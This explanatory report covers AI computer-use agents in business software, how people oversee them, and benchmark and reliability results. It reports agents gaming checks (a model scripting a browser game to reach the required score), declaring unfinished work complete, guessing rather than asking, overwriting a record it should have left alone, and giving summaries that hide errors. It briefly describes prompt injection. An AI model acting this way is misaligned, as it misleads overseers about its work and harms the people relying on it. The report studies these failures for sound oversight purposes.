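# Why AI agents that operate enterprise software still work under human oversight

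## What are these agents, and what does it mean to oversee one?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It is built around a large language model that can interpret images as well as text, the same sort of model that answers questions in a chat window. Other software connects the model to a computer so that its output moves a cursor and fills in forms. Companies have begun to use these agents in enterprise software, the systems a company runs on, such as those for accounting, customer records, purchasing, personnel and the service desk. In these systems, an agent's clicks change records that other people rely on and occasionally move money.

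Several makers now sell these agents as finished products and advise customers to keep a person involved. Human oversight means any arrangement in which a person can check, stop or reverse what an agent does. How useful an arrangement is depends on mundane details such as how often the agent looks at the screen and which of its clicks a person can undo.

### The working loop

The model never touches the computer directly. A go-between program, which the deploying company or its software vendor runs, passes messages between the two. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the cycle closely enough to follow one round of it:

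1. A person gives the task in ordinary words. The program sends it to the model together with a list of actions the model may request. Anthropic's list has 17 entries, among them taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing text and pressing a key combination.
2. The program captures the screen as a still picture and sends that to the model.
3. The model interprets the picture: which application is open, which field is empty, whether a warning has appeared.
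4. The model chooses an action and returns it as a short structured message. For a click, the message holds two numbers, the horizontal and vertical position in pixels, counted from the top left corner of the screenshot.
5. The program performs the click or keystroke on the real machine, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The cycle starts again at the third step.

The loop ends when the model replies with text and requests no further action, or when the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

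Some of the agents' failures follow from this design. The model sees still images rather than video. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, which accompanied the first release, compared this view to a flipbook and warned that the model could miss a notification that appears only briefly. The model can also click in the wrong place when a target is tiny or similar buttons are side by side, for example on an accounting screen with forty nearly identical rows. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and the company suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and state whether the step succeeded.

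That advice is in tension with a newer trend toward taking more actions between screenshots. Anthropic's current version can return several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because the later actions depend on the earlier ones having worked. OpenAI goes further and recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script that operates the screen, so that one message can contain loops and conditions as well as clicks. This saves time, but a lot can happen before the model or anyone watching sees the next screenshot.

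### Why companies work through the screen at all

Programs normally operate other programs through an API, a defined set of commands that needs no screen. Many business systems have no API because they are old, a supplier owns them, or nobody paid for one. They do have a graphical interface, the windows, buttons and forms that people use. Microsoft (2025) based its first pitch on this: "If a person can use the app, the agent can too."

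Agents are also attractive for work that crosses several programs. Graebel, a company that relocates employees for other firms, receives thousands of requests a year, mostly as free-form emails with attachments and special instructions. Staff had to enter these into Graebel's own order system, which had no API. According to Microsoft, an agent now reads the emails, checks each request against business rules, enters it through the order system's screens and passes exceptions along. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* (2026) quotes a customer whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems without APIs, and whose longest claims job fell from 32 minutes to 13 on the new version. Testimonials in vendors' announcements are decent evidence of which systems buyers still have to use, but weak evidence of how reliable the agents are.

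Companies automated work on screens long before language models, using scripts that replay a fixed series of steps, known as robotic process automation (RPA). A script finds each button by a fixed identifier, so if a redesign of the form changes that identifier, the script breaks until a developer repairs it. An agent looks at the new form and searches for the button, as a person would. Microsoft, which sells both, advises customers to keep scripts where the interface is stable and the procedure never varies, and to use agents for the parts that change. The advice makes sense because a script that cannot find its button will typically stop, whereas an agent may find another way to proceed. This flexibility is the reason to buy an agent, but nobody has checked the other way in advance, which is a good part of the reason to oversee one.

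An agent can also use a language model to decide what to do and an API to do it. Its actions are then named commands with named fields, such as "create payment" with an amount and a recipient. A company can allow the command that reads invoices but not the one that pays them, and an auditor can understand the log without screenshots. An agent that works through the screen has access to everything the logged-in account can reach, and its raw log lists screen positions and keystrokes.

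Shlomov, Oved and colleagues report in *From Benchmarks to Business Impact* how IBM handled this choice. Their agent can work through APIs or through a browser. For a pilot in IBM's recruitment-outsourcing business, the team disabled browser use for governance reasons and connected the agent to 13 read-only APIs. The business also decided where the agent could act alone and where a person had to approve. This was one pilot, short of full production, but it suggests that caution favours using APIs where a company has them and working through the screen only where it doesn't.

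In practice the categories overlap. Anthropic now offers a separate browser tool that reads the structure of a web page and acts on a particular field instead of a position in an image of the screen. Microsoft lets customers combine API commands, approvals and on-screen actions in one procedure.

### An invoice, from inbox to bank

In an invented example, a furniture maker buys timber, and the supplier emails an invoice for €4,180. An accounts clerk has handed the routine part of the work to an agent with access to the mailbox and the accounting system.

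| Step | What the agent does | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the email and reads the attached invoice | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Finds the supplier and the matching order in the accounting system | Nothing to undo |
| 3 | Types the invoice into a new entry and saves a draft | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| 4 | Posts the entry to the ledger | In effect: a second entry cancels the first, and both stay on record |
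| 5 | Prepares the payment, with amount, bank account and date | Yes, until the payment goes out |
| 6 | Releases the payment to the bank | No: once the bank has paid, the company can only try to get the money back |
| 7 | Emails the supplier that the money is on its way | No |

A "Yes" in the right-hand column holds only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A draft with the wrong amount does no harm on Monday, but it becomes a loss if it goes out with Friday's payments. An action can also become impossible to undo earlier than the table suggests. OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive information into a form as sending it. A web page can collect text as the agent types, so an agent that enters the company's bank details on the wrong site may have disclosed them before it clicks "Submit".

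An error is a wrong or missing result in the requested work, as when the agent enters €4,810 instead of €4,180. A side effect is an unrequested change or disclosure that the agent makes while pursuing the task, as when it alters the supplier's payment terms to clear a warning that was blocking the entry. An attack is an outsider's attempt to use the agent for their own purpose, typically by prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

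Developers do not always separate mistakes from attacks. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the company's first model of this kind, uses "model mistakes" to mean harmful actions the user did not intend, from a typo in an email to the permanent deletion of an important document, and it includes prompt injection among them. The difference matters a lot to the furniture maker, though, because an attacker would target the bank account, while a misread digit can fall in any field at random, and most fields are harmless.

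An agent can cause irreversible side effects even when no one is attacking it. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations for its 2024 launch, Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost.

### Three ways to oversee the work

With an approval step, the agent waits at a set point until a person allows the next action. In the invoice case, the obvious place is just before step 6. The clerk sees the supplier, the amount and the account number, and says yes or no. OpenAI trained its 2025 model to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, so that the user could check the work before it became permanent. If the agent misread the invoice in step 1, its summary will repeat the error, and the clerk will catch it only if they can also see the original invoice.

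A model can be trained to stop and ask for approval, or the go-between program can block certain actions until a person agrees. The second arrangement does not depend on the model's judgment, but it has to work with newer, faster loops. Anthropic tells developers to put the human check before each action, because one turn may now contain an entire multistep operation. If the program asks only once per turn, the clerk could receive "prepare" and "release" together. When the model writes scripts, the same problem arises in the environment that runs them, so OpenAI asks developers to enforce permission rules there as well as in the model's instructions.

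Live watching means that a person follows the agent's screen as it works and can take over. The clerk would sit through all seven steps and might see the payment terms change during step 3, where nobody had thought to require approval. OpenAI's first product required this kind of supervision on sensitive sites such as email. When Claude operates a Mac through Anthropic's coding tool, a notification appears, and the user can press Escape to stop the current action and take back control. Anthropic cautions that computer use may be slower than a person working the machine directly, so a clerk who watches an agent enter one invoice could probably have entered it herself. A faster agent would shorten the time she spends watching, but it would also give her less time to stop a mistake.

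In after-the-fact review, the clerk checks the agent's finished work the next morning by comparing the new ledger entries with the invoices, or by playing back the recording of a run that looks odd. Microsoft keeps screenshots and a log of each action's type, position and time. To show why these records are needed, it describes a team that finds an unexpected change and cannot tell whether the agent misread the screen, clicked the wrong control or ran into a hidden pop-up. The same announcement promotes overnight runs in which the agent logs in by itself with no one present, and review may then be the only check by a person. Review can be enough for steps 3 to 5 if it happens before the payment goes out. For step 6, it can show where the money went but cannot stop the payment.

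So the right form of oversight varies within a single task. The furniture maker could reasonably let the agent draft entries overnight, have the clerk review them in the morning, and hold every payment for approval.

### From public beta to business product

These products are new. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use to developers in public beta, the first such release for a frontier model. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the ability as experimental and error-prone and recommended starting with low-risk tasks. The model still had trouble with scrolling and dragging.

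OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own web browser, for paying individual users in the United States. Its model declined banking transactions, so it could not have done the furniture maker's sixth step. On 15 April, Microsoft announced an early research preview for businesses in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. One of the three uses it proposed was entering invoices into accounting systems. On 17 July, OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT, according to an update to its *Introducing Operator* (2025). On 7 October, Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) presented a specialised model that worked mainly in web browsers and was not yet ready to control a whole desktop.

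In 2026 the previews became products. Microsoft announced the general release of its agents on 13 May (Lazrek, 2026, *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*). On 24 June Google DeepMind added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its main models, for browsers, desktops and phones. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) lists an optional setting that requires the user's confirmation before sensitive or irreversible actions. Anthropic ended its beta on 20 August. OpenAI now advertises updating customer records as routine work for its newest generation of models, and its *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model waits for the user on consequential decisions.

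Although the beta has ended, Anthropic still tells users to always review Claude's actions and logs. It also tells them not to use Claude without human oversight for tasks that require perfect precision or involve sensitive information, and paying a supplier does both.

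## How much business work can the agents finish?

The best agents now complete more than 80% of computer tasks that take a person about two minutes. But Anthropic's best model of September 2026 finished only 41.7% of workflows that take a person an hour or two. These figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to different models and score automatically. Benchmarks are better evidence than customer testimonials, although their scoring has faults.

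### Short tasks and long ones

OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, gives an agent a real desktop with programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than one or two applications. The agent either passes or fails each task.

Agents' scores on it rose quickly. On a revised version called OSWorld-Verified, OpenAI reported 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, compared with 72.4% for people, according to the news site DevStyler. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%. The human baseline is not very high, since the people tested failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Still, agents seemed to have more or less learned to use a computer.

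Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *OSWorld 2.0* that such scores overstate what agents can do at work. The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its partners released this new benchmark in June 2026. It has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the previous version.

The new tasks are also less tidy. The agent has to gather facts from emails, files, chat messages and earlier records, and in ten of the tasks new messages change the requirements while it works. When information is missing or contradictory, the agent can ask a simulated user, a language model that answers from a fixed set of facts. The tasks run on replicas of 31 web services, so every agent starts from the same inboxes and accounts.

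When the agent stops, a program runs an average of 27 checks per task on the final state of the files and accounts. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes. The partial score is the share of a task's checks that pass, averaged over all tasks. The best agent in the June tests, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and strict completion of 20.6%.

Business software makes up a modest part of OSWorld 2.0, which is best understood as a general test of long office tasks. Research, education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks. Only one task requires the replica of Oracle's expense system, and only one requires the replica of Salesforce, the customer-records system.

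### An expense claim in 493 steps

The expense-system task shows what long office work involves. The user attended a conference and gave a talk at Stanford, and wants to be reimbursed. The receipts are in the mailbox and the charges are in the bank account. The reimbursement policy is already open, and the user mentions that an earlier claim contains their personal details.

In the run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent starts with the policy, which assigns an account code to each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It then opens the mailbox and works through the receipts. One receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists a nightly rate of $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 as well as the total of $2,353.99, so the agent could copy the wrong figure. At step 139 the agent opens the earlier claim to find the employee number and cost centre, which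 appear nowhere else. At step 249 it filters the bank statement by travel and compares four charges with the receipts.

Next, the agent writes a short program that assembles three supporting documents from screenshots of the evidence. It doesn't start filling in the form until step 290. It then enters five expense lines, attaches the documents, chooses an approver and submits the claim at step 492 of the 500 allowed.

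The claim earned a partial score of 76%. The location for the daily allowance was wrong, and a few images were missing from the attachments. The claim still looks finished, with a report number, five plausible lines and three attachments, so the approver can't tell from looking at it which checks failed. Strict completion counts the run as a failure even though the claim is mostly right. That seems reasonable, because the approver would have to go back to the policy and the receipts to find the mistakes, which is a good part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

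### Why success falls as tasks get longer

Yuan and colleagues had two people estimate how long each task takes, then grouped the tasks by length. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes, and 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes. Above that, its rate fell to about 5%, and it completed none of the 17 longest tasks, which take at least 163 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 showed nearly the same pattern, falling from 20% to zero. Each group has only 17 to 25 tasks, so one task more or less changes a figure by four to six points. The sharp drop somewhere past two hours is therefore clearer than any steady decline before it.

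Completion rates are low partly because an agent must pass every check to finish a task. Suppose a task has 27 checks and an agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all of them is 0.95^27, or about 25%. At 99% per check, the chance is about 76%. An agent can therefore pass nearly every check and still rarely finish a task, and each additional check lowers its chance of finishing.

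Failures tend to cluster in the same workflows, so some workflows come out entirely right while others go badly wrong. If failures were independent, an agent that passes 55% of checks would almost never complete a task, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of them. The clustering may be because one mistake can cause several failures. In the expense claim, an agent that misreads the policy at step 9 will carry the mistake into every line that depends on it.

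The same gap between partial and full success appears in work that involves no screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a legal benchmark in which the model reads case files and drafts documents. The median task has 56 criteria. The model met 90.8% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 19.1% of tasks.

Task length explains only part of the difficulty. Even on tasks shorter than 45 minutes, the agents in the June tests completed at most a quarter. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. One of these tasks is a hotel booking in which a promotional pop-up drifts around the screen. A person closes it without thinking. By the time the agent has taken a screenshot, located the close button and clicked, the button has moved, and more reasoning only lengthens the delay.

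Spending more on each task improved results only modestly. Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as much output text per task as GPT-5.5 and cost about $72 per task, compared with $25. Its partial score was five points higher, and its strict completion rate was 20.6%, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. Whether these gains justify the extra cost depends on how much a nearly finished task is worth to the company, and in accounting it may be worth very little.

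### What goes wrong

Agents lose information they have read. An agent may interpret a requested file format or naming rule correctly at the start of a task but ignore it at the end. Over hundreds of steps, it keeps much of the information it has gathered only as compressed notes in its own reasoning, and compression loses exact details. In the expense task, Claude Opus 4.7 carried most of the evidence through to the form, but the details of the daily allowance changed along the way. In its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra an experimental way to keep notes and search earlier parts of a session, because each summary can leave out something the model needs later.

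The agents also miss messages. In another task, an accountant asks the agent to fill in the month's purchase orders according to rules that a manager has posted in the team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager grants an exception for a camera. Later she raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules only at the start will fill in the orders using outdated rules. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

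When information is missing, agents tend to guess. In one task, the agent must apply for a visa document that requires proof of $18,000, but the bank certificate on file shows $12,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user for a new certificate and continued once it had one. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application. Only six of the 108 tasks were designed to test whether an agent asks, so they are weak evidence of how often any particular model does. But an agent that guesses doesn't consult the person who could have answered, which is a serious problem if the company relies on the agent to say when it is unsure.

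Agents often stop too soon. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to label what happened in each run, and people then verified the labels. In 90 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs and 86 of Claude Opus 4.7's, the agent stopped or declared the work complete while something important was still undone or insufficiently checked. GPT-5.5 seldom stopped for lack of time. It reached its limits in only one run, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 26. None of the models the team examined spent more than 7% of its effort on finding and fixing its own mistakes.

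The benchmark paper concludes that basic control of the screen is no longer the main obstacle, but its labels for the agents' runs only partly support this. GPT-5.5 had trouble reading or using the screen in 20% of its runs, but it avoided much of the screen work by writing code, which was its main approach in 71% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, which clicked and typed far more, had such trouble in 46% of its runs. Forgetting and failing to check are bigger problems, but a company whose software can be operated only through the screen should not assume that an agent will always read it correctly.

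### When the score is wrong

A benchmark can credit an agent for work it has not done. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grading program checks only the places along the way, a driving route passes. One OSWorld 2.0 task is meant to test how an agent reacts to a moving screen by having it play a simple browser game. GPT-5.5 reached the required score by running a script that played the game for it, so the score doesn't show how well the agent copes with a screen that keeps changing.

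A benchmark can also fail an agent that did the job. Claude Opus 4.7 asked for the new bank certificate and submitted the visa application properly, but it lost points because the scoring program mishandled the format of its answer. This may not have been rare. Yuan and colleagues found signs that the recorded result might not match what the agent had done or been asked to do in about 40% of the runs by each of the three strongest models they labelled. The possible causes included expired sessions, unexpected resets and scoring faults. Because these problems are plausible but unproven, 40 points shouldn't be added to any model's score, but they do suggest that the June figures were somewhat too low.

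The benchmark team tried to catch both kinds of error before release. Two people completed each task in full, and the team examined runs by several leading models for loopholes and unfair failures. A language model judged results that code could not check, such as whether an email suited its purpose. These judgments make up 11.5% of the total score, and in a trial on 20 tasks the chosen model agreed with people 98.5% of the time. Most scoring errors therefore probably come from the ordinary checking code, which is too strict about some things and misses others.

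Scores on repaired tasks can't be compared with scores on the originals, so the test makers number each release and accept comparisons only within the same release.

### The scores since June

Newer models do much better, but it is hard to say by how much.

| Model | Strict completion | Partial score | Who reported it, and on which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Yuan and colleagues, June release |
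| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues, June release |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% | Anthropic, August release with further fixes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic, August release with further fixes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August release with further fixes |
| Claude Opus 5 | not given | 70.2% | OpenAI, August release, offline tasks only |
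| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 65.7% | OpenAI, August release, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, August release, offline tasks only |

Anthropic tested its models on the August version of the tasks, with the makers' later corrections and some fixes to task setup and grading that Anthropic had reported to them. It averaged five runs and allowed the usual 500 steps. It scored a task as zero whenever Claude Fable 5.1's safety filters intervened, which probably makes the model look slightly worse than it is, although customers get the same filters. The company warns against comparing these results with those from earlier releases. The apparent doubling of strict completion between June and September comes partly from better models and partly from better tests, and the published figures do not separate the two.

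OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection, and it gives no strict completion figure for GPT-6 Astra. Such choices make the two rows for Claude Opus 5 differ by about five points, with 75.4% under Anthropic's conditions and 70.2% under those in OpenAI's table. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 in OpenAI's table is less than half that difference. These numbers don't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 is the better agent.

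A partial score also doesn't show how many tasks an agent finished. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had partial scores within a point of each other, at about 49%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. Claude Fable 5 had a partial score close to GPT-6 Astra's and completed 36.1%, so a reasonable guess is that GPT-6 Astra completed about a third.

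In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task in the full benchmark takes a person about an hour and a half. An agent that works as fast as Astra and fails a quarter of the checks could still save time overall if finding the failures takes less time than the agent saved.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page presents that model as the successor to Claude Fable 5.1, so the best agents in December 2026 probably score a little above 41.7%. They would have to improve much more than that to stop leaving something wrong or missing in more than half of long tasks. We don't know how an ordinary office worker would do on the same checks. The people who tried out the tasks showed that they can be solved, but not that most people would pass all 27 checks at the first attempt.

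OpenAI also lists Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work across many fields, under computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it, and Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5%. But according to Yuan and colleagues, graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks. In the rest, an agent can rely mainly on commands, files and code. The scores are therefore good evidence that agents can do professional work, but weaker evidence that they can do it through graphical software.

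### Accounting, customer records and the service desk

Two benchmarks come closer to the systems a company runs on. They test different things, and neither answers the question alone.

*EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six business applications, including systems for managing customer records, handling service-desk work, and planning purchasing and stock. Their screens are crowded, and they have strict rules about the order of steps. For example, a company may not be able to post an invoice until somebody has approved the purchase order and verified the stock. The agent receives the page as an image or a list of its elements, and it clicks and types much as a person would.

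The 1,756 tasks came from the applications' own databases. A program examined how the tables relate to one another, and a language model turned those relations into requests, each paired with a database query. This makes results easy to check, because the benchmark can look up whether the right record exists instead of judging from a screenshot. The builders confirmed that each query runs and returns something, but a query can do both and still not match the written request, in which case an agent that follows the request would fail.

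GPT-4.1 completed 47.6% of the tasks, compared with an estimated 85% for people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which attempted only part of the set, reached 28.8%. Both models are several generations behind those in the table above, so their scores are a poor guide to what a company could buy today. A more lasting result is that training raised an open model's success rate from 24.0% to 56.9%, ahead of GPT-4.1. Mo and colleagues trained it on successful runs through tasks of the same kind, then had it practice further by trial and error. Some of the gain probably reflects familiarity with these six applications and this style of request, but that familiarity would be useful to a company that uses the same accounting system every day.

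*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), from the customer-records software company Salesforce, tests current models without a screen. The agents work through tools, which are named commands like those an API provides, while a language model plays the customer and replies to the agent's messages. The 555 tasks come from nine areas of business, including retail, payments, travel and the service desk. To pass, an agent must meet every condition declared in the task. These conditions cover which commands it must use, with what details and in what order, what it tells the customer, what the records look like afterwards, and what it must not touch.

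The sixteen systems passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first and Claude Opus 5 second, and the top eight were within three points of one another. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average pass rate of 56%, and setting up new customers or staff was the easiest, at 90%.

The tasks are too different to attribute the difference between 83.6% and 41.7% to using the screen. The systems in CRM-Agent-Bench issued between two and eight commands per task on average, while Claude Opus 4.8 needed hundreds of actions in OSWorld 2.0. A fair test would give the same agent the same long job twice, once through the screen and once through commands.

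CRM-Agent-Bench shows that an agent's own account of its work can be misleading. In one run, an agent charged a customer twice for the same $15.50 purchase. Its reply was fine, and it had used the right command and acted in the correct order. The mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Across the sixteen systems, Banerjee and colleagues counted 650 runs in which the reply to the customer passed but the task failed, about one in ten of the runs in which the reply was checked. A benchmark that checked only the replies would have counted all 650 as successes, and a supervisor who read only the agent's summary might do the same.

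The benchmark's checks are also imperfect. They protect only the records that a task names, so an agent could damage another record and still pass. They may also be too strict in the 164 tasks that prescribe an order of actions, where an agent would fail if it reached the right result by a different and perhaps harmless route.

In 165 of the tasks, the conditions include something the agent must not do, such as use another customer's details or change a protected record. The agents respected these prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but met all the conditions in only 66.8%. Not all of the other 8.8% of runs caused damage, because the benchmark also counts forbidden attempts that the software refused. In most of the failed runs (644 of 876), the agent did nothing forbidden but got part of the permitted work wrong or left it out.

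## Why does an agent that has succeeded once still need checking?

An agent that completes a task once may fail the next time, even on the same computer with the same instructions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran one agent ten times on each task of a benchmark. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. One successful demonstration therefore shows a company that the agent can do the task, but gives little evidence of whether the next run will succeed.

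### Counting repeated success

The scores in the previous section describe single runs or averages of several. Pass^k is stricter because it measures the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times, count the successes, c, and calculate what share of all possible selections of k runs contains only successes. This share is C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Averaging this share over all tasks gives the Pass^k estimate.

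Suppose a company tries an agent four times on each of three jobs:

| Job | Successes in four runs | Share of single runs that succeed | Share of pairs of runs in which both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice | 4 | 4/4 | 6/6 |
| Book a credit note | 2 | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| Reconcile a bank statement | 0 | 0/4 | 0/6 |
| Average | | Pass^1 = 0.50 | Pass^2 ≈ 0.39 |

The four credit note runs form six pairs, and only one pair contains both successes. The average for pairs is therefore (1 + 1/6 + 0) / 3, or about 0.39. Squaring the overall success rate would give 0.25, which is too low because the agent never failed at invoices. Two agents with the same overall success rate can differ a lot in Pass^k, depending on whether their failures are concentrated in a few jobs or spread across all of them.

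Another common measure is Pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs. In the example, Pass@4 is 0.67 because the agent completed two of the three jobs at least once. This measure suits a programmer who can generate several answers and keep the one that works, but it is a poor fit for bookkeeping, where a failed attempt may already have changed the books.

The reliability study tested an agent that combined OpenAI's GPT-5 with software called Agent S3 on OSWorld, the benchmark of roughly two-minute desktop tasks. The results imply that the agent always solved 36% of the tasks, never solved 22%, and solved the remaining 42% on some runs but not others. In a separate test with three runs per task, the same agent succeeded in 57.6% of runs. If it had had that same chance on every task, it would have succeeded ten times in a row on only about 0.4% of them. So the agent did some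 tasks dependably, but for a larger group the outcome was partly luck, and a single success can come from either group.

GPT-5's successors score far higher on single runs of these tasks and presumably repeat their successes more often too, but how much more often is less clear. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of releases had brought much smaller gains in reliability than in accuracy. Its reliability index differs from Pass^k because it combines consistency across runs with tolerance of disturbances and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. The study gives a reason not to infer reliability from accuracy, but it predates the models of late 2026 and so doesn't measure what companies can buy today.

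### Why the same task turns out differently

Randomness is one likely reason an agent can succeed at a task once and then fail at it. A language model normally chooses each next piece of text partly by chance, so two runs can diverge from the first click. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed that chance from three smaller open models by making them always choose the most likely continuation. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Also giving each model a fixed written plan did not consistently help.

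Even with the model's randomness turned off, all three agents solved fewer tasks three times out of three than they did in a single run. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer. If a window opens half a second later, the agent gets a different screenshot and may choose a different action. Some customers cannot turn off the model's randomness, because OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 required a setting that leaves it on.

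The team then tested three stronger models on less mechanical explanations. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in all three runs:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
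| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

For the second row, the team changed the wallpaper, the mouse pointer size, the dock position, the icons and the time zone. None of this affected what the agent had to do, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lost more than five points, which is too much to put down to chance. GPT-5 lost almost four, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5 was already so inconsistent that the changes made no difference. Business screens change like this all the time, through software updates or because a colleague has rearranged the columns, so an agent that passed a trial may face a slightly different screen a few months later.

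Unclear instructions mattered more. In one task, the user asks the agent to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, which is a sensible reading, but the benchmark required changing it for all future documents. In another, Kimi K2.5 had to add a "note" to a slide and inserted a comment, but the benchmark required speaker notes. An agent may interpret the same instruction differently from one day to the next. The furniture maker's clerk has the same problem if she tells the agent to use "the date" on an invoice that has an issue date, a delivery date and a due date.

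To measure the effect, the team had a language model rewrite each instruction to state what the scoring program would check, then corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand. GPT-5 gained about 12 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about six. Explaining the mistake after a failed attempt helped more, especially for Kimi K2.5, which went from 35.7% to 63.4%. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts, but agents did worse when they learned only that they had failed than when they also learned why.

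A company could expect smaller gains than these from writing better instructions, because whoever clarified the task had seen the scoring rules. One original task asked for five addresses, but a faulty scoring program accepted exactly three. When the instruction was rewritten to ask for three, the agent went from no successes to three out of three. The change repaired the benchmark but did not make the agent more dependable. The font and slide examples, however, are ordinary ambiguities that a clerk who knows what she wants could have cleared up in a sentence.

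The last two rows concern changes of plan. An agent may fill in a form by clicking through it on one run and by writing a script on the next, and one approach may fail more easily than the other. The team compared successful and failed runs of each task and gave the agent a plan for its next runs, with advice on what to do and avoid. After two rounds, GPT-5 scored more than seven points higher than with clarified instructions alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first lost four points and then recovered most of them. The researchers suspect that its scripts made changes that never appeared on the screen, so the program comparing the runs missed them and gave incomplete advice. The method also requires knowing beforehand which runs succeeded, and in a company a person would have to check that.

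No condition in the table brought any model above 71%.

### Simple questions and weak eyesight

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of newer models in a different way. It gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When passing a family required answering each of its four variants correctly four times, the same models passed an average of only 85.8% of the families.

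A small difference between models on single tries can become a large one when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the first measure and by 29.4 points on the second. Some of that gap comes from Claude's safety filters, which blocked a few harmless questions. Averaged over the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it sometimes got right.

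These figures don't carry over directly to office work. The questions are single exchanges without tools, and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had failed during development, so the error rates are higher than on a random sample of easy questions. The types of error are more useful to know. About 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its all-correct rate fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. An agent could similarly misread a digit on a scanned invoice and get the wrong result even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

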